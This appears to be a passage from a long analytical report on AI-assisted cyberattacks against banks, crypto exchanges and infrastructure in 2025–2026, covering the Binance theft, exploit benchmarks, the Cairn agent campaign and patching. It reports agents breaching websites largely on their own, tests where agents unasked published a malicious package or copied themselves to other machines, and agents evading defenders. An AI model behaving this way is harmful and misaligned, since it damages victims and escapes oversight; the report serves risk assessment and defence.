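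Dual approval is weaker than it sounds if both approvals happen on the same network. An agent that collects passwords as it moves through that network can use two of them to order a payment and confirm it. It is much harder to get past a person who telephones Harbour Transit on a known number before approving a large transfer. But people can also approve the wrong thing. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Cyber Heist*, describe how hackers tricked the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit into authorising an apparently routine transaction that gave them control of its system. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the theft at about $1.5 billion.

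Fraud detection software scores a payment before releasing it, so it can keep up with an AI agent without human help. An agent could study months of a bank's payments and make its own payments look normal. However, it has few chances to practise, because every blocked payment may alert staff.

Reconciliation and reversal work best when they happen quickly. The Bangladesh attackers delayed reconciliation by choosing a long weekend. Instant payment systems such as Pix make reversal harder, because the money arrives within seconds at any hour and the thief can send it on at once. An agent could split the proceeds among hundreds of accounts faster than a human gang, but somebody would first have to open those accounts and pass the identity checks.

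### The Binance theft

North Korean hackers have largely moved from banks to cryptocurrency. TrendAI's *Modern Bank Heists 2026* reports that the Lazarus Group, North Korea's financial hacking operation, has switched from attacking SWIFT terminals to stealing cryptocurrency, which it can turn into money outside normal banking controls. TrendAI sells security products, but its account is consistent with past thefts. The hackers who robbed Bangladesh's central bank kept less than a tenth of what they tried to take, and later thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges were far larger.

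The largest came on October 29, 2026, when attackers stole funds from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance estimated the total impact at about $6.3 billion, but this is not a confirmed amount stolen, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. The analysis company Chainalysis initially estimated $5.9 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

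The attack took months. In June, a Binance engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. The security team caught it and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer and interviewed him several times. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), they then had him download a coding exercise that infected his work computer with malware Binance's security software did not recognise.

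On October 20 the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two more engineers, one of whom had permission to install software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used that permission to reach the service that signs transactions, and gave their own program partial control over a hot wallet, an internet-connected store of coins from which customers can withdraw. Binance found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallet's secret keys.

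TRM Labs, another analysis company, said the attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes, as quoted in The News' *Binance confirms advanced EIP-7702 exploits and compromised DevOps laptop*. That is roughly $300 million a minute. A cap of $100 million an hour, enforced somewhere the attackers could not reach, would have stopped more than 98% of the theft, but it would have delayed customers' withdrawals on busy days.

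The theft was more reversible than cryptocurrency's reputation suggests. Much of the haul was in stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency), which their issuers can freeze. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, around 45% of the total. But TRM found that the thieves had moved $2.4 billion beyond any issuer's reach. Binance promised to cover its users' losses.

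The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. AI played some part, but there is no public evidence that an agent planned or ran the attack. The engineer's search for a coding tool gave the attackers an opening, and the internal AI tool helped them reach other machines, though exactly how is unclear. Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short time and concluded that the thieves had automated their laundering, which an ordinary script can do. People apparently conducted the fake interviews, including one by live video.

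The internal tool is the more useful warning for banks, because an AI assistant that can act on many employees' computers gives an intruder a ready-made route between them, even if the intruder has no AI of their own. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, recommends that institutions limit which tools and systems their AI agents can use and require human approval for high-impact actions.

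### Theft from blockchain contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Some run automatic exchanges, and others make loans. Anyone can send a transaction to a contract, and many contracts have public code. If a mistake in the code lets someone withdraw more than they put in, no clerk or fraud department has to approve it. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that such losses are often instant and irreversible.

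These contracts are also easy to test on. Researchers copy a blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. The copy behaves like the original but involves no real money. They then give an agent some starting funds and measure how much it gains.

Anthropic and outside researchers published an early benchmark of this kind in December 2025. It contained 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together produced working exploits for 207 of them, worth $550 million in simulated theft. The models' training data could have included some of those attacks, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million.

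The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two zero-days, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so an attacker would have made $218.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 541 real attacks across nine blockchains. The best combination of model and software scored 43.7% on writing exploits, 37.5% on finding flaws and 23.4% on fixing them. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, took $57.4 million in simulated money over 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $478 in total.

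Human thieves had already emptied these contracts, and the benchmark contained only contracts with a flaw to exploit, so the result does not mean that an attacker could now steal $57 million by spending $478. Anthropic's search of new contracts is closer to what a thief faces, and it barely broke even. But it used models from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Repeating the search with the best models of late 2026 would give better evidence of the present risk than another test on old attacks.

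There are signs of real attacks of this sort. *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (OECD, 2026) reports that Boltz, a service for exchanging bitcoin, suspended its swaps in the summer of 2026 after attackers used AI to find flaws faster than it could fix them, and that users' funds stayed safe. The entry is an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence.

Faulty contracts are no longer the main problem, even in cryptocurrency. The security company CertiK, cited by The National, found that the largest breaches of 2026 came from stolen credentials and compromised devices. The benchmarks show that agents can find and exploit mistakes in financial rules when nothing else protects the money, but they are weaker evidence about banks than about cryptocurrency. An agent cannot download a copy of a bank's ledger and practise on it for $2.39, and a working exploit would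 still have to get past the controls on payments.

### What financial authorities said in 2026

Financial authorities began issuing warnings soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In May, the IMF's main concern was that many institutions rely on the same software and suppliers, so one flaw could disrupt several at once. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors committed that month to mapping the cyber risks of AI models, and Britain's Treasury, central bank and financial conduct regulator issued a joint statement on the subject.

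In July the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the letter, gave them until October 31 to submit action plans. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote that AI made existing risks faster and larger rather than introducing "entirely new risks". She advised banks to assume that intruders would get through their outer defences. The ECB also postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months so that banks could concentrate on this work.

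The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, was more alarmed. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) calls the new models a "structural increase in systemic cyber risk" for which no fully effective remedy exists.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised the subject with the G20 in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among those countries. Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal" (empty machines).

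These warnings rest on good evidence about what the models can do and much weaker evidence about what will happen to banks. The authorities relied heavily on the results from ExploitGym and AISI's undefended ranges. Crisanto and colleagues describe two real cases in most detail, the Mexican government break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face, and neither involved banks. They also found that large financial institutions disagreed about whether frontier AI was a systemic threat or something their existing risk management could handle.

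The ESRB concedes that there is little data on how the models perform in real attacks. It illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios, without estimating their likelihood. In the mildest, criminals use AI against smaller banks and cryptocurrency companies. Most of the banks suffer minor losses and one fails, while several cryptocurrency companies suffer catastrophic damage. This scenario is plausible, given how much more thieves have taken from exchanges than from banks.

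Aldasoro and colleagues report that the number of critical vulnerabilities published rose from 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after April 1, 2026. Defenders are also using AI to look for flaws, so the rise does not mean that attackers had twice as many ways to break in. The researchers caution that the count also depends on the size of the software industry and of the security research community.

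Data on actual attacks in the first nine months of 2026 are more reassuring. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked 7,500 cyber-extortion attacks across all industries in that period and found none that AI had run automatically, according to Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a Financial Times article. Some of the attackers may still have used AI tools, and the count stops just before the sharp rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn.

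Most of the measures the authorities asked for are precautionary, and many would be worthwhile even if the forecasts are too pessimistic. For example, a bank that can restore its ledger from a clean copy is better off after any attack, whether by a person or an AI system. Crisanto and colleagues found that regulators were mainly tightening existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

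## From one system to many

In autumn 2026 a criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites for about $50 each. Breaching some of many targets is much easier than disabling many at once. Attackers have also hit dozens of water and energy sites within a day or two, but nobody has established that AI agents ran those attacks.

### Some targets or all of them

Suppose an attacker sends agents against Harbour Transit and nine similar tram companies, and each attack has a 30% chance of success. If the result of one attack does not change the odds of another, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the attacker has about a 97% chance of getting into at least one company. The chance of getting into all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

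Now suppose all ten companies use the same remote-access device, and the attacker gets into all of them if it finds a flaw in the device and into none if it doesn't. If the chance of finding a flaw is 30%, the average number of victims is still three, but a breach of all ten companies is about 50,000 times more likely than before.

Most real cases fall in between. A shared flaw may open ten tram companies' networks, but stopping the trams may take a further step that depends on each company's equipment. If the flaw opens the networks in 30% of attempts, and the further step then works 80% of the time at each company independently, all ten companies stop in only about 3% of attempts, but at least five stop in almost 30%.

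| Companies affected | Independent targets | One shared flaw | Shared flaw, then a local step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97% | 30% | 30% |
| At least five | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| All ten | 0.0006% | 30% | 3% |

*Chances in an attack on ten companies, if each company or shared flaw gives a 30% chance and the local step works 80% of the time.*

A thief needs only a few victims, and it hardly matters which, but a government that wants to stop public transport across a country has to disable most of the operators on the same day. It therefore has to find something the operators share.

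An attacker can reach many targets by running agents in parallel, exploiting identical devices, going through a shared supplier or releasing code that spreads by itself. With parallel agents, each attack succeeds or fails roughly independently of the others, while the other three routes can compromise many targets together.

### A hundred websites for $5,000

Reuters revealed the website campaign on October 19, 2026, in a story that NDTV carried as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The original research is Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), published by the security company NorForge. Cairn is a free, open-source platform that coordinates AI agents. Fagerland found more than 20 Cairn control panels that apparent criminals had left open on the internet, which let him watch their agents work.

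In Cairn, each attack is a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents post everything they discover on a shared board, use it to decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal or give up. A person can add hints. The most active hacker, who wrote in Chinese, described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 characters and seems to have used a program to enter the targets. Fagerland linked 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects to this operation.

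Between September 25 and mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. They got into more than 100. The goal was to install a web shell, a hidden program that lets an intruder return and run commands. The hacker apparently planned to make money from the shops' payment systems later.

A successful break-in took just under 23 hours on average, so the successes alone add up to about 2,300 hours of agent time in three weeks. That means an average of four or five attacks were running at once. The real average was higher, because the failures took time too.

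Fagerland estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000 in tokens, or $50 per success. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian report on the campaign, also cites his estimate of about $5 per project, including failures. The two figures are consistent if roughly one attempt in ten succeeds, which was the average across the groups he studied. The agents seem to have run on DeepSeek's inexpensive V4.1 Flash model inside Claude Code. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, but Zero Energy is a far harder target than an online shop.

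Some of the work was skilled. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main website, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported tricking its server into running their commands. Fagerland had assumed that such agents would need some supervision.

The damage is less clear than the number of victims. Deere, the farm equipment maker, found no sign that the intruder had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had hit a separate site that held only product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken, if any, and The Next Web could not confirm every break-in. There is no sign that the agents tried to shut anything down.

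The campaign is strong evidence that one person can now breach some sites out of many with very little effort, but poor evidence that the same person could breach a chosen set. The agents succeeded at about one site in 12. At that rate, an attacker who wanted ten particular shops would breach all ten about once in 60 billion attempts, assuming that success at each shop was independent of the others.

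### Identical exposed devices

An attacker who finds a way into one device can often use the same method on every copy of it. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries, according to Intelligibberish's *A Low-Skill Hacker Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in 5 Weeks* (2026). The attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and used no zero-days.

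Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* reports that one chatbot helped write the attack scripts, while another helped the attacker go deeper into a network. Both articles are second-hand summaries of research by Amazon, so their details should be read with some caution. The AI seems to have assisted a person who ran the campaign, whereas the Cairn agents did nearly everything themselves.

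#### Polish energy sites

Attackers had already entered Polish energy sites through firewalls of the same make. On December 29, 2025, they struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cyber emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

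According to SecurityWeek, the sites all had FortiGate devices that anyone could reach from the internet, with default credentials and no two-factor authentication. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant in December 2025 by a different route, a private mobile data network. The team had never seen attackers use that route and needed more than three months to investigate it.

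Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the attacks did not affect energy generation or distribution. However, the attackers disabled some important equipment beyond repair, according to Dragos, quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

CERT Polska and Dragos name different Russia-linked groups. CERT Polska's evidence points to the group other companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack, with moderate confidence, to the group behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

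Some of the destructive work was partly automated, but ordinary scripts can do that. A language model may have written part of one of the file-destroying programs. There is no public evidence that AI agents planned or ran the attack.

#### Minnesota water systems

On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's IT agency told the Hacker News that the incidents were similar in timing, method of access and type of infrastructure (*Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). Most involved technology for monitoring and controlling equipment remotely. Officials have not named the products, the weakness or the attacker.

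The utilities may have shared weak security practices more than a particular device. Tenable, quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), notes that small utilities often run their controls through consumer remote-access software or leave PLCs open to the internet. They rarely have security staff for these systems. Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, because the group has attacked similar utilities before.

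The figure of 30 exaggerates the disruption. *Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Systems Being Investigated* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the figure includes every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, whether or not water service stopped. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant. For a few hours, the city could supply only the water in its tower.

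Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communications with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. Its crews kept the system running by hand, and water levels and quality did not change. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services going.

Nine systems in Michigan were attacked as well, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* also reports attacks in New Jersey and several other states. It says the United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, so the 39 attacked in Minnesota and Michigan are a tiny share.

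Officials have not said that the attackers used AI. The August warning about Siemens S7 controllers described AI-written scripts, but it did not connect them to Minnesota.

### Shared suppliers and updates

An attack on a supplier can cut off service to all its customers at once, even if their own defences are good. About 300 Indian banks lost service this way after the attack on C-Edge. Software updates give attackers an especially powerful route into customers' computers, which install them automatically and often run them with extensive privileges.

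In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of a Financial Times article.

A faulty software update can do similar harm without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out one that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights, and disrupted hospitals and banks. Antena 3 reports that in late 2026 American officials blamed hurried updates for failures that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries and stopped air traffic across the United States.

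An attacker with AI agents could target a supplier instead of attacking each of its customers separately. The agents could make hundreds of attempts on that one company, and a single success might reach all its customers. However, they would also have to get a malicious update past the supplier's tests and approvals without anyone noticing.

In tests by Anthropic and AISI, agents made partial attempts at software supply-chain attacks without being asked: one published a malicious software package, and another tried to add malicious code to a public project. No public case involves an agent sending a harmful update to an infrastructure operator.

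A shared supplier may also explain the attacks on refrigeration in European supermarkets in 2026, though this is only a guess. The cyber arm of Britain's intelligence services responded by securing tens of thousands of fridges and freezers. Shops often rely on outside companies to monitor their refrigeration, so a common controller or service provider is plausible. There seems to be no public account of what the affected freezers had in common, and no proof that AI was involved.

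### Code that spreads by itself

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without an operator. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which investigators attributed to North Korea, infected computers at hospitals, banks, factories and other places in more than 150 countries. It relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so it could not use that flaw on updated machines. NotPetya exploited the same flaw but also stole passwords, which let it reach many computers that had the fix.

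Both worms had a fixed set of methods for spreading and could not infect a machine if none of those methods worked on it. A worm that carried an AI agent could look for a different way into each machine.

In a 2026 study, Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that investigates dangerous AI abilities, showed that AI agents could break into other machines and run copies of themselves there. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines on their test network vulnerable, so the study does not show how far such agents would spread on the internet.

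The size of AI models is a serious obstacle to a worm that carries its own. WannaCry was a few megabytes, while a capable open-weight model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes and needs powerful graphics processors. Harbour Transit's office computers would run one too slowly to be useful, and its signal cabinets could not run one at all. The worm could instead be a small program that sends questions to a model elsewhere. The model's host could then stop every copy of the worm by closing the attacker's account, unless the attacker hosted the model or ran it on stolen computing power.

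Worms are also hard to confine to their targets. NotPetya's makers were attacking Ukraine, but it hit Russian companies too. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told the Financial Times that his worst reasonable scenario is an accidental, runaway attack that uses some AI, like a faster WannaCry or NotPetya. Ambulances would have to turn back and shops would be unable to take payments. He doubts that such an attack would be fully automated.

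Martin's scenario is plausible because it requires no knowledge of industrial equipment. A worm that wiped Harbour Transit's rosters and dispatch computers would stop the trams even if the signals still worked.

### What still limits large attacks

AI did the most work in the attacks that caused the least physical disruption.

| Attack | What the targets shared | Known effect | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
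| Online shops, autumn 2026 | Little beyond the type of business | Access to over 100 websites | Agents did nearly all the work |
| Firewalls, early 2026 | Make of firewall | Access to over 600 devices | Helped a low-skilled attacker |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Make of firewall and weak logins | Ruined equipment, no power cuts | No agents established |
| Minnesota water, July 2026 | Method of access and type of technology | One plant offline for hours | None established |
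| Supermarket freezers, 2026 | Not public | Emergency work on tens of thousands of units | None established |

*Attacks on many targets in 2025 and 2026.*

The pattern partly reflects who the attackers were. Criminals want access they can sell or use, and the states suspected of the Polish and American attacks didn't need AI agents. But it also reflects real obstacles, some of which AI weakens more than others.

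#### Differing equipment

Different products require different exploits. In Poland, the attackers had to deal with control equipment from three makers, Hitachi Energy, Moxa and Mikronika. Even copies of the same software can differ enough to make an exploit fail.

AI weakens this obstacle more than any other. Claude Mythos 5.1 adapted the PHP2Shell exploit to a new server within hours, and an attacker could run hundreds of such jobs at once. RAND found that Claude Code could write and run exploits for known flaws on demand, which used to require a skilled programmer. Forescout's PLC experiment showed a smaller gain for industrial equipment, although newer models would probably do better.

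#### Site-specific engineering

Causing precise physical damage has always required detailed knowledge of the target site. Before the United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, they spent years preparing and built a physical replica of the centrifuge systems to test it on. Attacking thirty different factories might require a separate replica for each.

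Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, says hackers can now use language models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents. That saves research time, but a manual does not describe how a particular site is wired. An agent that learned the wiring from the operators' screens would still have to repeat the work at every site and test its conclusions on live equipment.

An attacker who only wants to cause an outage can skip most of this. Shutting down Braham's controls stopped its water plant, and there is no sign that the attackers needed to know how the treatment process worked. Site-specific engineering therefore protects much better against simultaneous explosions at many sites than against simultaneous outages.

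#### Detection after the first attacks

An attacker who breaks into more sites is more likely to be noticed, and the first victim to notice can warn the rest. Suppose each site has an independent 5% chance of spotting an intruder in a given week. An attacker with access to one site has a 95% chance of going unnoticed that week. With 30 sites, the chance falls to 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

Speed weakens this protection. If parallel agents let the attacker get into all 30 sites and strike within one day, the chance that anyone notices first falls from 79% to about 20%. Agents are also noisy, which would make detection more likely. A warning helps only if the other sites act on it. Signs of the Polish attack go back to March 2025, nine months before the damage.

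Attackers can be careless too. The hackers had not protected their own tools, so Fagerland could see the targets. The Cairn panels contained passwords and access keys, and a scan confirmed that 11% of the secrets it found there still worked.

#### Timing and duration

An attack on many sites has the greatest effect if the sites all fail together and stay down. Ordinary scripts can start the damage at a set time, so AI adds little to that part. The attackers in the Polish case hit more than 30 sites in one day, during snowstorms and freezing weather. The difficulty is keeping access to every site until the chosen day.

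Outages also have to outlast the victims' reserves. A water tower can cover a short stoppage, and crews can run pumps by hand. The Minnesota utilities could respond at the same time because each had its own staff. One company with many sites is in a worse position because the same staff must cover all of them, as Harbour Transit's three technicians would have to do with 60 signal cabinets. If an attack destroys equipment, operators may also compete for the same few specialists and spare parts.

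AI can shorten the preparation for an attack, and agents could keep attacking while staff try to restore the system. But agents cannot stop a worker from closing a valve by hand. Manual control will probably remain an obstacle for longer than differences in software.

### Amodei's forecast and the replies

In an essay in autumn 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This is a forecast of capability and does not address whether anyone will let agents try.

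Some of the necessary abilities already exist. Cairn's agents share discoveries, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left messages for one another without being told to. AI abilities are also improving quickly, as the jump in scores on Zero Energy shows.

Running more agents would not be enough alone. The website campaign cost about $4 per site attempted. At that price, trying 100 million websites would cost more than $400 million, and over 90% of the attempts would fail. A swarm would need much better success rates, stolen computing power or flaws shared by a large part of the internet. PHP2Shell was close to being such a flaw, but attackers still had to adapt it to each server.

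Lee thinks the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but greater than most realise. He agrees with Amodei that people will die, but expects the deaths to come from human attackers using AI against industrial equipment. Methods that once belonged to intelligence services and armies are now available to criminals. He also fears that Russian hackers could feed what they learned from attacking Ukraine's power grid into a model and use it to attack on a larger scale.

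Lee points to a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems in 2017. Their malware unexpectedly shut the plant down, which may have prevented a major accident. He believes defenders could win but will not do what is necessary.

Charl van der Walt, who leads security research at Orange Cyberdefense, argues that AI is revealing security problems rather than creating them. His team's count of cyber-extortion attacks rose from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, while the number of active gangs rose from 33 to 114. The average number of attacks per gang rose only from about 45 a year to 62, so most of the growth came from the increase in gangs.

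His team had found no extortion attack run by AI up to September, but its count would not include the website campaign, which began on September 25 and had a different purpose. The count is also weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2027.

The attacks so far support Lee's account of the present danger. People chose the targets in the website campaign, and the attacks that disrupted water and energy sites have no established link to agents. The attacks do not refute Amodei's forecast, which is about models that may not exist yet. The two men's views would differ less if agents learned to operate unfamiliar industrial equipment reliably, because the human attackers Lee worries about could then use a swarm too.

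## Patching, detection and limits on access to models

Infrastructure operators can probably protect themselves better by disconnecting equipment and preparing to work without it than by installing updates faster, because much of their equipment cannot take updates quickly. Security staff may catch an AI agent that gets in, but public tests have barely measured this. Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders more time, though in mid-2026 the best downloadable models were only four to seven months behind them on hacking tests.

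### Finding flaws first

Software companies can use the same models as attackers to find vulnerabilities in their own products. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws, according to Adevărul. Anthropic also started Project Glasswing to help leading technology developers and cybersecurity agencies prepare for such models. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and browsers, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC.

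A flaw stays dangerous until somebody has confirmed it, written and tested a fix, and installed it on every affected machine. AI has sped up the discovery of flaws. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), Britain's NCSC had told organisations in May to expect a wave of fixes for decades of neglected problems.

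Each fix can also help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program. Mythos Preview had such fixes to work from when it wrote its V8 exploits for ExploitBench. An operator that puts off an update may therefore be in more danger after the fix comes out than before.

### The PHP timeline

PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, 81 days after the security company Calif had its first ideas for an attack and more than two months after Calif confirmed that its demonstration worked.

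Everyone who ran PHP then had to act much faster. October 21 was a Wednesday, so a company that waited for the weekend left its servers exposed for three days. An AI model could adapt a working exploit to a new server within hours. According to SC Media UK, by October 26 attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

CISA urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* lists banking, airline, telecommunications and government services among those affected, along with Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. Organisations caused some of this disruption deliberately by suspending services while they updated them.

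### Equipment that is slow to update

Harbour Transit could update PHP on its ticket website the day the fix came out. The forgotten network device at a tram stop also runs PHP, but its manufacturer would first have to build the fix into new firmware, and may no longer support that model.

The interlocking would take even longer to patch. After any change to its software, the supplier has to show that the interlocking still blocks conflicting routes. A safety assessor may have to approve it again, and Harbour Transit has to close the line for a night to install the update. If the company does these installations twice a year, a finished fix waits three months on average. The delay is reasonable because a faulty update could remove the check that prevents two trams from being on the bridge at once.

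Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, expects the surge in newly found flaws to make old equipment harder to protect. He argues in the trade magazine POWER that many businesses will secure their current products and drop older versions, which would leave operators with a lot of unsupported software and firmware. His company sells equipment and security services to these operators, but the prediction is plausible, because attackers can use an agent to find flaws in a 15-year-old controller as easily as its maker can, and the maker may see little profit in fixing them.

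For equipment without fixes, Simonovich recommends measures such as installing firewalls, segmenting networks and allowing only approved programs to run. He also advises operators to keep copies of known safe settings.

Many attacks work even when software is patched quickly. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop the WannaCry worm, told the Financial Times that most attackers will not spend money on zero-days if they can get in free by tricking people into giving up their passwords (phishing).

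### The November 2026 outages

Updates can also cause failures. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, within about a week. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that organisations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. The published causes do not confirm his suggestion, and for air traffic they contradict it.

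| Outage | Published cause | Link to hurried security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect in a fix from July | No sign of hurry |
| Air traffic | Faulty router installation | None |
| NSA internal systems | Trouble during scheduled maintenance | Suspected by a former official |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Not established |
| Apple | Internal update | Not established |

*Causes of the main US outages of November 2026.*

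The air traffic failure began with a telecommunications upgrade. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports testimony by FAA head Bryan Bedford that a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in Arkansas on October 21. He returned on November 13, did not realise that the fibre line had a fault, and forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages that destabilised the network. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

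Warner himself has said that physical upgrades to fibre lines, not patching, caused this outage, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*. Reports that hurried security updates stopped American air traffic are therefore wrong.

Microsoft's outage involved a fix that the company had introduced slowly. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that the fix had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect partly because they used weaker machines. In November, extra traffic arrived while about 14% of server capacity was out of service, and the defect overloaded the rest. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected type of server in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

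Warner's explanation may still be right for some of the smaller outages, since companies now install many more fixes. But IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that Warner called his assessment preliminary and gave no technical findings. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, said only that she suspected multiple patches had caused the NSA's trouble. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee his gut feeling was that the timing was a coincidence.

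The Microsoft case is still a useful warning to signalling engineers that a fix can pass its tests, work for months and then fail under conditions that nobody tried.

### Agents and active defenders

AISI's published cyber ranges do not show whether a good security team would catch an AI agent, because nobody responded to alarms on any of them, even Zero Energy.

RAND calls for tests with human defenders but warns that they cost more than tests without them and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. If one team catches GPT-6.2 Astra and another misses it, the difference may be due to the teams, and evaluators would have to repeat the test many times to find out. They can run an AISI range without defenders overnight and repeat it a dozen times on the same network.

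The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Hugging Face's staff eventually caught OpenAI's agents, but Australian officials missed the Medicare breach altogether. GPT-6 Astra is probably not much stealthier than GPT-5.6 Sol, since they scored nearly the same on Irregular's evasion test.

Newer models could still be harder to catch because they are faster. Suppose a security team has a 20% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and cutting it off. An attack that lasts 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, would succeed about 3% of the time. One that lasts 5.3 hours, the model's fastest time, would succeed about 31% of the time.

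Software can cut off a suspicious computer faster than a person can. Banks already use a similar approach when they hold unusual payments, and a false alarm usually delays the customer. A false alarm in Harbour Transit's control centre could disconnect the dispatchers and stop the trams. Operators will probably automate the response in their offices first and leave decisions about the control centre to a person, which could delay the response if that person is asleep when an attack starts.

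### Disconnection and manual operation

The NCSC published new advice on December 1, 2026, alongside the Zero Energy results. According to Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, it told organisations to:

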